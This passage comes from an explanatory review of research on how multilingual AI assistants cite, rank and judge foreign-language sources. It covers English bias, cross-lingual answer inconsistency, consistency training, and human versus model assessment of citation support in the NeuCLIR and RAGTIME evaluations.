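When Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write the reports in the same languages, models tended to do best with documents in the language of the question rather than in English. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the language of the question and all the others were in English. The right document may have been easier to pick in this arrangement because it was the only one not in English. Larger models' accuracy varied less, and they sometimes did better with English documents. For Swahili questions, Llama 3.3 70B was right 90.4% of the time when all the documents were in English, and 87.9% when the right document was the only one in Swahili.

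The boldest claim in *Linguistic Nepotism* is that models frequently cite English documents that are irrelevant to the question. To test this, the team gave models one relevant passage and one on a related subject that didn't answer the question. In one example, a model asked for the length of the Omo River cited an English passage about where the river forms instead of a Korean passage that gave the length, 760 kilometres.

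The full results are less dramatic. With both passages in English, Llama 3.3 70B cited the relevant one for 97.4% of 231 questions. With the relevant passage in Arabic and the irrelevant one in English, it did so for 93.5%, nine fewer questions. With Swahili in place of Arabic, the drop from the all-English result was three questions. Aya23 8B's accuracy fell much more, from 73.6% to 56.7% for Swahili. Accuracy fell in 41 of the 48 combinations, so the effect is real, but "frequently" fits only the weaker models, and relevance mattered much more than language for the stronger ones.

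### Which documents reach the model

In these experiments, the model receives its documents directly. In a working system, a search component first ranks thousands of candidates and passes only the top few to the model, and language affects that step too.

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured the effect by translating documents after a search and ranking them again. If a document moves from tenth place to fourth once it is in English, it has gained six places out of a possible nine. Their score is the total gain across documents as a percentage of the total possible gain, with a move down counted as zero. Because only upward moves count, even a random reshuffle of a long list would score about 33, so scores near that level are little evidence of any preference.

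For questions in Portuguese, the score was 46.6 when the documents were translated into English, 39.2 when they were translated into Portuguese and 33.4 when they were translated into Korean, so the ranking software favoured English even over the language of the question. English also scored highest for questions in French, Italian and Spanish, and it scored 56.0 for questions in English. The bias is strongest for an analyst who searches in English, and an Arabic story with the right answer may never rank near the top.

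Park and Lee also tested how well four models answered when all their documents were in one language. The models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, are small and old by current standards. On Korean questions they scored about 50 out of 100 with Korean documents and between 20 and 38 with the same documents in English. Some of this difference may come from the script of the answers, because the score counts matching strings of three characters. A model that reads an English page and gives a correct name in Latin letters gets no credit for it if the reference answer is in Korean script. The difference is therefore a weaker reason to translate everything into the user's language than the scores suggest.

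Sometimes a search finds no documents to rank. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that when researchers sent automatically written medical queries to Google, every English query returned something, while 54.8% of the Basque queries and 31.4% of the Kazakh ones returned no documents.

A system can also favour English by design. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models to search first in the language of the question and then in all the other languages together. From the third search onwards, their system uses only English, because English collections are the largest. This rule is sensible for most questions, but it would not suit one about a tender that only Arabic newspapers had covered.

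### When the sources disagree

The documents so far have all agreed. The analyst's problem is worse when documents conflict. The Russian story says that the export quota will end, but an English page might well say that it will continue.

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted contradictory sentences in collections of real news articles. A sentence in one article might name John Delcroft as the original lead singer of Cinderfax, an invented band, while a sentence in another article, written in a different language, might give him a different surname. They asked a model for the singer's name, then swapped the languages of the two sentences and asked again to see whether the model's choice followed the name or the language.

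The 12 models almost never mentioned that there were two answers. GPT-5.2 reported both names in none of 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of news, and in 13 of 2,400 with about 25,000 words. This was partly because the instructions told the model to reply with only the full name. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that line in some further trials, models detected more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority. They also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. Other studies have found that strong models catch around 60% of planted contradictions when they are asked to look for them and allowed to reason first. An overseer could make that request without reading the sources.

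When the models did pick one name, most chose the Russian version less often than chance. Several favoured Chinese, mainly in the longest collections, and the models generally tended to favour the language of the question. The pattern was similar in models from Chinese and Western companies. If someone asks in English about a Russian quota, both the bias against Russian and the bias towards the question's language work against the Russian source. However, the contradictions were about invented people, so a model had no way to tell which name was right. With real events, it might give more weight to a newspaper it recognises.

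In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), Ki, Zhang and colleagues used real facts that editors had added to a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali and that were missing from the English article on the same subject. (Dayeon Ki also led *Linguistic Nepotism*.) The model received both articles, and the researchers changed only the language of the question. They discarded any fact that was older than the model's training data or that the model could already supply by itself, so that it had to rely on the articles. In a second version, GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the English article to give a different name, number, date or place, so that the two articles conflicted.

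When the English article lacked the fact, the five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did about equally well with questions in either language. They found the answer in the Korean article even when the question was in English. Three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. When the two articles conflicted, answers strongly tended to match the article in the language of the question. The analyst and a Korean colleague could each ask the same assistant the same question in their own language, with the same two articles, and get different facts. Neither would learn from the answer that the other article existed.

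Additional training reduced this difference by up to 61.5%. But an equal split between two articles wouldn't make the answer right. The training makes the choice of source depend less on the language of the question, whereas the overseer needs to know that her sources disagree.

Excluding facts that a model already knows makes the experiment cleaner but leaves out a common case, in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) examines that case and finds that the outcome again depends on the languages of the question and the source. Testing what models recall without any documents requires separate experiments.

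Tests that use conflicting sources can also be easier than they look. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) introduces a system for questions on which Chinese and English snippets disagree. The system did much better than a single request to a language model, but a simple rule-based program got a perfect score on the same benchmark, so success there requires very little understanding of either language. The paper does not claim that the results would hold for documents from a real search.

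### Documents that began in English

Nearly all of these experiments depend on translations out of English. Google Translate produced the documents in *Linguistic Nepotism* and the news articles that Östling and Kurfalı used. Ki and colleagues tested the simplest objection, that bad translation explained their results, and found almost no relationship between an automatic estimate of each document's translation quality and the accuracy of its citations. The human translations from the Jehovah's Witnesses are stronger evidence against it, although they cover only one publisher's religious articles.

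Neither addresses the separate objection that a translated text is not much like one written in Russian for Russian readers. A translation usually keeps the English original's structure and explanations, while a Russian trade journal may use abbreviations and refer to officials and earlier decrees that its readers already know. The English original may also have been in a model's training data. Da Silva and Eicher found a gap of 0.076 for articles that models could have seen in training and 0.086 for newer ones. The difference is small and its interval just reaches zero, but it suggests that familiar texts make models look slightly better at reading foreign ones. The Wikipedia study comes closest to the analyst's case, because editors wrote the facts in the other language and those facts were missing from the English article.

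The studies also differ in how well they represent the assistants people use. The citation test needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so Ki and colleagues ran it only on open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same test on a current commercial model. Results for newer models are mixed. These models can find a fact that only the foreign article contains, and their scores drop moderately when a whole article is in another language. But GPT-5.2 mostly ignored contradictions, and the newer models in the Wikipedia study tended to favor information in the language of the question.

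Da Silva and Eicher compared 16 languages with English and Portuguese, but the 16 do not include Russian, Chinese or Arabic, so the gap has not been measured for the analyst's three languages. Portuguese is probably the nearest guide to all three. Its gap of 0.061 may be mostly a difference in wording, or it may include dropped qualifiers and wrong figures, and she can't tell which from a word-overlap score.

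## Experiments that ask the same factual question in several languages

A model can also answer from what it learned in training, without reading any document. It may then give different answers to the same factual question in English and in Korean, which researchers call cross-lingual factual inconsistency. Since the model reads no article, the difference can't come from misreading or mistranslating one. This matters to the wheat analyst because her assistant might rely on memory to fill gaps in its reading of a foreign story. She might also test the assistant by asking her question again in Russian, with a translator's help, and would need to know what a different answer meant.

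Models' answers are often inconsistent across languages when the questions are hard. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) put 783 questions to the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, each in 12, 31 or 42 languages. The model got 9 questions right in every language, 292 wrong in every language, and the other 482 right in some languages and wrong in others. Many of the questions were about obscure local matters, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer mixed results.

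### Measuring the distance between answers

A model may change its answer when someone repeats a question, so one answer per language is a poor sample. For this reason, Manev (2026) asked four models each question ten times at each of two randomness settings in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*. The questions covered seven kinds of fact in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Another model translated all the answers into English, so that "Moskau" and "Moscow" counted as the same answer.

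One of the questions concerned the citizenship of the chess champion Boris Spassky, who was born in the Soviet Union and later became a French citizen. Suppose that a model gives these answers (the numbers are invented):

| | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers in English | 8 | 2 |
| Ten answers in Spanish | 4 | 6 |
| Average share | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far each language's answers lie from the average of the two. If P stands for the English shares, Q for the Spanish shares and M for their average, then:

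D(P, M) = sum over all answers of P × log₂(P ÷ M)

distance = √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

For English, D is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or 0.132. The same calculation for Spanish gives 0.117. The average of the two is 0.125, and the distance is its square root, 0.35. The distance is 0 when the two languages produce the same mix of answers and 1 when they have no answer in common.

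Manev's average distances ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. By subject, they ranged from 0.13 for capital cities to 0.41 for occupations. A person can have several occupations, so part of the higher figure may come from different answers that are all correct, as with Spassky. The measure also doesn't account for accuracy, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer in both languages would get the best possible score, 0.

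Chance alone produces some distance too. If a model wavers between two answers, its responses to ten questions in English might split 7–3 and its responses to the next ten 5–5, a distance of 0.17 within the same language. Manev argues that the differences between languages are more than sampling noise because they appeared at both randomness settings. Comparing two batches in the same language would be a more direct check.

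### Lasting differences and run-to-run variation

Repeating a question helps with some errors but not others. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the right year in Hindi, the language of the only Wikipedia article about the organisation. In other languages its answers were scattered over many years but centred on 1992, so averaging enough of them would give a year close to the right one. If the answers had centred on 1950, asking again would only have made the wrong year look more certain.

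To find out which pattern is more common, the team asked each question ten times in each language and combined the answers. The more answers they combined, the closer the results in different languages became. They estimate that no lasting difference remained for about 90% of questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and for about 95% of exam questions that mixed languages. Those shares include questions on which the languages agreed from the start, so they don't mean that 90% of the errors were noise. The study covers only languages that are fairly well represented in training data.

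Turning off the randomness in a model's answers can hide how unreliable they are. At its normal setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash dated Kreeda Bharti to 1991.7 on average, with a typical spread of 8.4 years. With randomness off, it gave the same wrong year, 1986, every time. An overseer who took repetition as a sign of reliability would have trusted that date.

Another remedy was to show the model five translations of the question along with the original. For GPT-5, this raised the share of questions answered correctly in both the original language and another language from 50.9% to 54.8%. For DeepSeek-R1, the share rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. The translations came with the test questions, whereas an overseer would have to rely on whatever translations she could get.

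Bandarkar and colleagues put typical run-to-run variation in their models at about 2%, though it was considerably higher in languages with fewer resources. They also asked GLM-4.5-Air 250 questions in 11 different English wordings, and it gave both right and wrong answers to 76 of them. When they asked the same questions in 31 languages, that number rose to 158. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of translation, because 31 versions give the model more chances to make an error than 11 do. Every translation also changes the wording, and the 76 mixed results within English show that a change of wording can be enough to make an unstable answer switch between right and wrong.

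Some differences between languages do persist. In *XLGoBench*, Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Piratla's, ran about 140,000 prompts with puzzles such as ranking players from a list of match results. All four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, did reliably worse in some languages than in English at medium levels of difficulty, and the gaps were largest in Tamil and Telugu. Native speakers had checked the few sentence templates behind the puzzles, so translation errors are an unlikely cause. The puzzles don't require remembered facts, so a model can be less accurate in one language than in another even when it doesn't have to recall anything.

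### Rejecting false statements

A model that seems equally accurate in two languages on true statements can be less accurate in one of them on false statements. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing one of the names or things it mentions. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned all the true and false versions into sentences in eight languages, and five models judged each sentence true or false.

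Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accepted 85.4% of the true statements in German and 88.4% in Korean, but it rejected 58.0% of one kind of plausible false statement in German and only 29.8% in Korean. A test with only true statements would have missed this weakness in Korean. Part of the gap comes from a tendency to answer "true" in Korean. The model was also worse at distinguishing true statements from these false ones in Korean, where it accepted the true ones only about 18 percentage points more often, compared with about 43 in German.

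Qwen3-14B had the opposite tendency and accepted just 21.6% of the true statements in Korean, so its high score for rejecting false ones is not evidence of knowledge. Gemini showed no comparable gap, but it had the advantage of having written the sentences. The models with the largest gaps are small and old, and Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean. Still, the result is a reason not to check a claim by asking a model in another language whether it is true. A tendency to agree has less effect on the answer to an open question, such as what happened to the export quota.

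### Why the answers differ

The simplest explanation is that a fact appears in the training texts in one language but not in another, or that the model never learned it from any of them. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NaijaFacts* with 100 questions about official Nigerian statistics, such as the fertility rate. They asked the same questions about Britain and the United States, and put every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In English, eight models averaged about 50% on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The best score on Nigeria in any language was 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions but by only 9 on the Nigerian ones, where the models knew less to begin with. The answers come from few sources, and 81 of the Nigerian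 ones come from a single survey report.

A model may also learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. The clearest way to test this is to control the model's training data. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) did this with an English-Persian model, to distinguish between facts carried over from English, facts learned in Persian, and lucky guesses based on cues in the question. Only a small fraction of what the model had learned in English carried over, and most of that concerned subjects known around the world. Even matching answers don't prove that the model uses the same stored fact in both languages, since *Skill Issue* (2026) cites evidence that models often store the same fact twice.

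*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that a difference in script predicted failure to transfer knowledge better than the language or its family did. Supplying the key names in their original script helped most when the scripts differed. Piratla and colleagues found that doing this closed 60–70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models. The original spelling may help a model identify who the question is about, or it may give the model access to knowledge stored under that spelling, but the experiments can't show which.

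Park and colleagues doubt that script is the main cause, because Korean and Japanese use different writing systems and had similar losses. That argument is weak, since neither language uses the Latin alphabet. Their Arabic results are better evidence, because Llama did badly in Arabic and Mistral Nemo did not, which points to differences in the two models' training.

Bandarkar and colleagues found evidence that a model uses some of the same components across languages. They studied GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each piece of text. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They then switched off those experts, about 20 out of 5,760, and asked again. The model lost 48.0% of its correct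 answers, compared with 5.0% when they switched off the same number at random. With the selected experts off, it could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions correctly in any language.

The method looks for experts that the successful languages share, so it would miss a fact stored separately in each language. The experts may also help retrieve a fact without storing it. Making them more active did not help in the languages that had failed.

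The remaining explanation is that a model finds the answer but fails to put it into the language of the question. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) examined how an English-centred model, OLMo 2 7B, ranked possible answers at each stage of its processing. In a Spanish example, "London" ranked high in the later stages while "Londres" stayed low.

Afolabi and colleagues tested the same idea by asking questions in the Nigerian languages and requesting answers in English. Accuracy on the Yorùbá questions rose by only 1.9 points, so they concluded that expressing the answer was not the obstacle. But they ran this test only on the Nigerian statistics, most of which the models didn't know in English either. The British and American questions would have been a better test because there were 22 to 24 points to recover.

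These causes can all operate in the same model. Missing knowledge best explains the Nigerian statistics, while trouble with names or wording better explains why a model gives a fact correctly in some languages but not in others.

### Training models to agree

Training can reward a model for giving the same answer in every language, but the model may then agree with itself on a mistake. Von Rad and colleagues built a set of 58,807 multiple-choice facts in 12 languages and a reward that avoids paying for shared mistakes. The model answers each question separately in all 12 languages and receives:

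reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂ + bonus

Each r is 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that isn't among the options. The bonus is 1 if all 12 answers are right. So 12 right answers earn 13 points, and 11 right answers with one wrong option earn 11. Choosing the same wrong option in every language earns 0.

They compared this reward with ordinary training on correct answers and with direct consistency optimization (DCO). *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced DCO and reported more consistent answers across 26 languages. DCO trains a model to give equivalent answers similar probabilities in different languages, whether or not the answers are true. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 and for Qwen 2.5 7B, which had more multilingual training. Accuracy is for the nine languages with the most resources,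 and the last column comes from a separate test in which models wrote their own answers.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Consistently right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 languages | Accuracy without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, no extra training | 46.7% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| OLMo 2, correct answers | 50.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 25.9% |
| OLMo 2, DCO | 47.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
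| OLMo 2, PolyFact reward | 49.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 33.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, no extra training | 54.2% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, correct answers | 61.1% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, DCO | 59.4% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, PolyFact reward | 59.4% | 7.7% | 1.7% | 57.1% |

Changes in agreement between languages often did not match changes in accuracy. DCO nearly quadrupled the share of facts that OLMo 2 got right in every language, but it also nearly tripled the share it got wrong in every language, and overall accuracy rose by less than one point. With Qwen 2.5, DCO also improved multiple-choice accuracy, but the gain disappeared when the model had to write its own answers. The PolyFact reward did little to increase OLMo 2's agreement but improved its written answers in most languages, including Arabic, where the share correct rose from 7.9% to 20.7%. None of the methods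 clearly improved results on a harder test of general knowledge, and both models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

After DCO, answers that matched across languages were no less likely to be correct than before. Of the facts that OLMo 2 answered consistently in all 12 languages, the share it got wrong fell from 47% to 39%, and for Qwen 2.5 it fell from 24% to 20%. But each model also repeated more of its mistakes in every language, so an overseer who relies on disagreement between languages to find mistakes would miss more of them.

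Manev tried, with little or no retraining, to make Gemma 3 12B answer questions in English as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country, which brought its answers closer to the target in eight of nine comparisons. Another method, steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. It worked about as often on the chosen questions but worsened answers to others. In one setting, the Bulgarian pattern made results worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for 36.

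Since an instruction was enough, Manev concludes that the inconsistency comes at least partly from which answer the model selects, and that the other answer was already available. The target was the model's answer in the other language, whether or not it was true, so a smaller distance does not mean fewer errors.

### Using a second language as a check

Suppose the analyst's assistant gives different answers in English and Russian to a question with only one right answer. If the assistant is one of the strongest models and the question is about local facts, it would usually be a mistake to trust the English answer, even though models have read far more English. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. On facts about a particular region, all four commercial models did better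 in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. When they got such a question right in only one of the two languages, that language was the original in 61% to 73% of cases.

Translation may account for some of this advantage, because Gemini 3.5 Flash also did 5.6 points better in the original language on subjects such as mathematics, where the region makes no difference. On the regional questions, 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English, so whether to trust the English or the original-language answer depends on the model.

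Agreement across languages is harder to interpret. A model that has never learned a fact can be wrong in every language, as most models were about Nigerian statistics. Romanou and colleagues found that on 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. These questions were concentrated in certain countries, notably Ghana and Nigeria. A model can also repeat in several languages a false claim that was common in its training texts. Agreement does rule out some accidents, such as a guess that changes with each run, and Piratla and colleagues found that answers agreed across languages more often when the model was confident in the original language.

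A model can also answer from what it learned in training when it appears to be using a document, as da Silva and Eicher's models probably did with questions about articles in Fon. The Egyptian wheat price could also have come from training, if the model reproduced the price from an earlier tender and attached the link to the Arabic story. The analyst could ask the question again without the article or web search. If the price stays the same, the article may have contributed nothing to it. Even an accurate price from training would be of little use to her, because a model's training ends months before the news she needs, so the price would be from an earlier season.

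## Evaluations in which bilingual assessors check the citations

If an assistant takes a price from memory and links it to an Arabic story, anyone who reads Arabic can find the fault by opening the story. In a few large-scale evaluations, complete systems search foreign-language documents and write answers from them, and bilingual assessors check whether the documents support the answers. This evidence comes closest to the analyst's situation, although research teams built most of the systems and she would probably use a commercial one.

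### Correct answers without support

Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) were the first to study citation support across languages, in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*. They tested CORA, a 2021 system that gave short answers to questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. CORA searched Wikipedia in many languages and wrote its answer from the top few passages, most of them in English or the language of the question. For each answer, three raters judged whether each passage supported it.

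Among CORA's correct answers, the share with no support in any passage was 46.9% for Japanese, 32.7% for Bengali, 32.5% for Russian, 19.6% for Finnish and 6.9% for Telugu. The team had expected nearly all the correct answers to have support, since CORA generated them with the passages as input.

Some of these answers were lucky guesses to yes-or-no questions. In other cases the passage was on the right subject but lacked the fact needed to support the answer. Asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese", but the passage described the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma. CORA is small and old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, but they show why an overseer can't infer from a correct answer that the cited passage supports it.

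### Judging in the user's language or in English

Muller and colleagues collected the judgments in two settings. In the first, raters read everything in the language of the question, with any passages in other languages translated by Google Translate. This is what a Telugu-speaking user would see. In the second, English speakers, who are easier to hire as raters, read everything in English, with the question, the answer and any foreign passages translated the same way.

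Verdicts differed between the two settings on 4.1% of the Telugu examples, 5.2% of the Japanese, 6.7% of the Bengali, 7.5% of the Russian and 10.5% of the Finnish. These differences are small, given that raters within a single setting disagreed with their own group's majority in 2% to 14% of cases.

When the team reviewed the data by hand, they found no disagreements caused by translation errors. Some disagreements seemed to come from what the raters already knew. For example, when asked how many countries there are in the United States, CORA answered "50". English speakers accepted a passage about the 50 states as support, while Telugu speakers rejected it.

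English speakers who relied on machine translation usually reached the same verdict as people who read the user's language, which is encouraging for the analyst. But the answers were a few words long and the passages came from an encyclopedia. The raters were also not doing a bilingual reviewer's job, because nobody in either setting compared an answer in one language with a source in another.

### English reports from Chinese, Persian and Russian news

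The 2024 NeuCLIR pilot used bilingual assessors. Four teams submitted 51 runs, each containing one system's reports on all the requests. Each run drew on news in one language and gave up to two citations per sentence. One request came from an imagined Hollywood reporter who wanted to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* had each been the highest-grossing film. NIST's assessors judged whether each cited document gave full, partial or no support, and whether the report answered each of about 14 questions that the reporter would want answered.

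One system, which apparently used GPT-4o, had the best citations in all three languages. Lawrie and colleagues report that the cited documents supported 84.0% of its sentences from Chinese news, 91.9% from Persian and 87.4% from Russian. The median runs reached about 56%, 57% and 50%. Persian has fewer digital resources than Chinese or Russian, but its scores were no lower. But different people judged each language, and the Persian assessors may have been more lenient.

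Even the best runs answered only about a third of the questions, sometimes because the news in the language they searched didn't contain the answer. On average, assessors found no answer in the Persian collection to 3.45 of the 13.8 questions per request, or a quarter of them, compared with 0.86 in the Russian one.

### How RAGTIME scores a report

The 2025 RAGTIME track let systems combine languages. Its collection has 1,000,095 news articles in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, from August 2021 to July 2024. Systems received a request in English, such as one from an archaeologist who wanted theories about how Machu Picchu was built, and wrote an English report of up to 2,000 characters. Every assessor read English and one of the other three languages. They judged reports on 34 of the 61 requests, in four steps:

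1. They read documents that the systems had found or cited, in the original language, and wrote the useful facts down in English.
2. They turned those facts into questions with answers, called nuggets, that a good report should cover. There were 16 per request on average.
3. Someone who read the document's language compared each sentence with each document it cited, and chose full, partial or no support.
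4. They marked which nuggets each sentence contained. This step required only English.

The main scores are:

sentence support = sentences that every cited document fully supports ÷ all sentences

nugget coverage = nuggets that appear in supported sentences ÷ all nuggets

F1 = 2 × support × coverage ÷ (support + coverage)

If six of a report's ten sentences are supported, and those six contain four of the 16 nuggets, its support is 0.60, its coverage is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.35. F1 is low if either support or coverage is low, so a system can't get a high F1 by writing one safe sentence.

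A true sentence can fail this test. If it combines a fact from a Russian story with one from a Chinese story and cites both, it gets no credit, because neither story contains the whole claim. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses a milder measure that counts each citation separately, so a sentence with two good citations out of three adds two successes and one failure. The same sentence fails under RAGTIME's rule. That rule may partly explain why one team, which averaged 3.4 citations per sentence in its short reports, had support scores that were all below 0.13.

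### Multilingual and English-only results

The track received 47 multilingual runs and 14 that used only the English articles. The table gives the scores from the human assessment, which a model had to finish.

| | Sentence support | Nugget coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best multilingual score on each measure | 0.643 | 0.232 | 0.145 |
| Median of the 47 multilingual runs | 0.432 | 0.161 | 0.102 |
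| Best English-only run | 0.530 | 0.152 | 0.107 |

Three different runs had the top multilingual scores. The run with the best coverage had a support score of only 0.312, so it found more of what the reader wanted but was worse at citing it.

The F1 column looks wrong. The top run has support of 0.550 and coverage of 0.227, which should give an F1 of 0.32, more than twice the published 0.145. Averaging over requests can lower the result a little, but all the multilingual runs are off by a similar factor or more, as if someone had left the 2 out of the formula. That mistake would hardly affect the ranking, but the F1 values themselves seem unreliable.

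The best English-only run had better citations than the typical multilingual run and slightly lower coverage. This isn't good evidence that foreign sources make citations worse, because no team entered both tasks and one team with very low coverage submitted 10 of the 12 scored English-only runs. The requests also called for information found in at least two languages, which probably put English-only systems at a disadvantage on coverage.

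The multilingual scores also include citations to English articles. In the short reports, every team cited English articles more than those in any other language, and one team cited only English articles. Lawrie and colleagues don't give separate support scores for Arabic, Chinese and Russian citations, which the analyst would most like to have. NeuCLIR's scores for Chinese and Russian are closer to what she needs, although its pilot was smaller and had slightly different rules.

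RAGTIME also allows a rough comparison between systems that read the original documents and systems that read translations, and for these systems the choice made little difference. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describe a run that wrote its reports entirely from machine translations and scored 0.487 for support and 0.201 for coverage. A sister run, which, judging by its name, used the originals, scored 0.476 and 0.204. In another such pair from the same team, the version with originals had slightly better support and slightly worse coverage.

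### The missing judgments

The assessment required 25,032 judgments about whether a document supported a sentence. Because of an error in sending out the work, assessors made only 17,071 of them. The organisers had GPT-5 Mini supply the other 7,961, almost a third of the total.

They tested GPT-5 Mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. Its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. If the sample was half supported and half unsupported, and both figures refer to the supported pairs, the results would have been roughly these:

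| | GPT-5 Mini accepted | GPT-5 Mini rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor found support | 407 | 93 |
| Assessor found no support | 92 | 408 |

Precision is the share of pairs accepted by the model that the assessor also accepted, 407 out of 499. Recall is the share of supported pairs that the model found, 407 out of 500. An error rate of 18.5% would mean about 1,500 wrong labels among those the model supplied, or 6% of all the labels. Many of those errors would cancel out in a system's average.

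Precision also depends on what share of the pairs are supported. If only 40% of the missing pairs had support, the same model would be wrong about a quarter of those it accepted. Human judgments are not a perfect standard, though. When the organisers checked a small sample of the assessors' work, they agreed with the assessors about as well as the model did.

To see how much the gap mattered, Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the scores twice, counting every missing pair first as unsupported and then as supported. They compared each new ranking with the published one using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of runs in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half of them. For sentence support, the correlation was 0.905 when missing pairs counted as unsupported and 0.482 when they counted as supported. The organisers concluded that GPT-5 Mini had been very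 strict. But in the 1,000-pair check, the model seems to have accepted about as many pairs as the assessors did, so perhaps the missing pairs were worse than average.

If the model was too strict, the published scores are too low. As an extreme case, suppose that it rejected every pair that people had not judged, that these pairs were spread evenly and that each sentence had one citation. Among the sentences that people did judge, the median would then be 0.63 instead of 0.432, and the best score would be 0.94 instead of 0.643. The true scores are probably lower than these, but the published results don't show by how much.

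The optimistic and pessimistic versions did not rank the runs in nearly the same order, so the gaps must have been spread unevenly. Some runs therefore depend more on GPT-5 Mini than others, and small differences between runs mean little. The same problem affects coverage, because a nugget counts only if it is in a supported sentence.

### Models as judges of citation support

Human assessment is slow and expensive, so the organisers also tested an automatic judge, Auto-ARGUE, which used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Its median support score for the multilingual runs was much higher, at about 0.77 compared with 0.43 from the human assessors, though the missing judgments may account for some of the difference.

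The run that wrote from translations shows one way an automatic score can mislead. It checked each of its citations, replaced the bad ones if it could and otherwise deleted the sentence. Auto-ARGUE gave it 0.902 for support and gave the organisers' baseline 0.771. Human assessors ranked the two the other way, giving the self-checking run 0.487 and the baseline 0.550. The run used Llama 3.3 70B, which is from the same family as Auto-ARGUE's judge model, and two similar models are likely to miss the same errors.

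The organisers concluded that citation accuracy is nearly solved for systems that include reasonable checks. That fits the automatic scores, several of which are above 0.9, and perhaps the best results from NeuCLIR, but not the human assessors' scores, unless the missing judgments distorted them badly.

Auto-ARGUE was better at ranking systems. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.663 for sentence support, so the two put about 83% of pairs of runs in the same order. For coverage, the correlation was 0.549, or about 77% of pairs. Agreement was weaker for a system's support score on a single request, where an ordinary correlation was 0.440. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two systems. The judge is much less reliable for an overseer deciding whether she can use a single report, though it might help her choose which sentences to send to a bilingual reviewer.

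Auto-ARGUE also needs people. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that Auto-ARGUE's good agreement with human judgments on NeuCLIR depended on nuggets that people had written.

Muller and colleagues had better results with short answers. After training on 250 examples, Google's PaLM 2 matched the raters' verdicts in 92% to 96% of cases, depending on the language. But most passages didn't support the answer, so even just checking whether the answer's exact words appeared in the passage was right 86% to 90% of the time.

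Model judges can be stricter than people as well as more lenient. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compared a model with NIST assessors on English reports and found that the model was stricter about whether a report contained a nugget. A different model or prompt might have given another result. An overseer therefore can't correct for a judge's bias without first testing that judge against people on the same kind of report.

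RAGTIME had a second set of reports, with a limit of 10,000 characters, which only Auto-ARGUE scored because human assessment was too expensive. The organisers suggest that systems fabricate more as reports get longer, but the evidence is weak, since the self-checking run's automatic support score was slightly higher for long reports (0.918) than for short ones (0.902). The analyst's two pages would fall between the two limits.

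### Results from 2026

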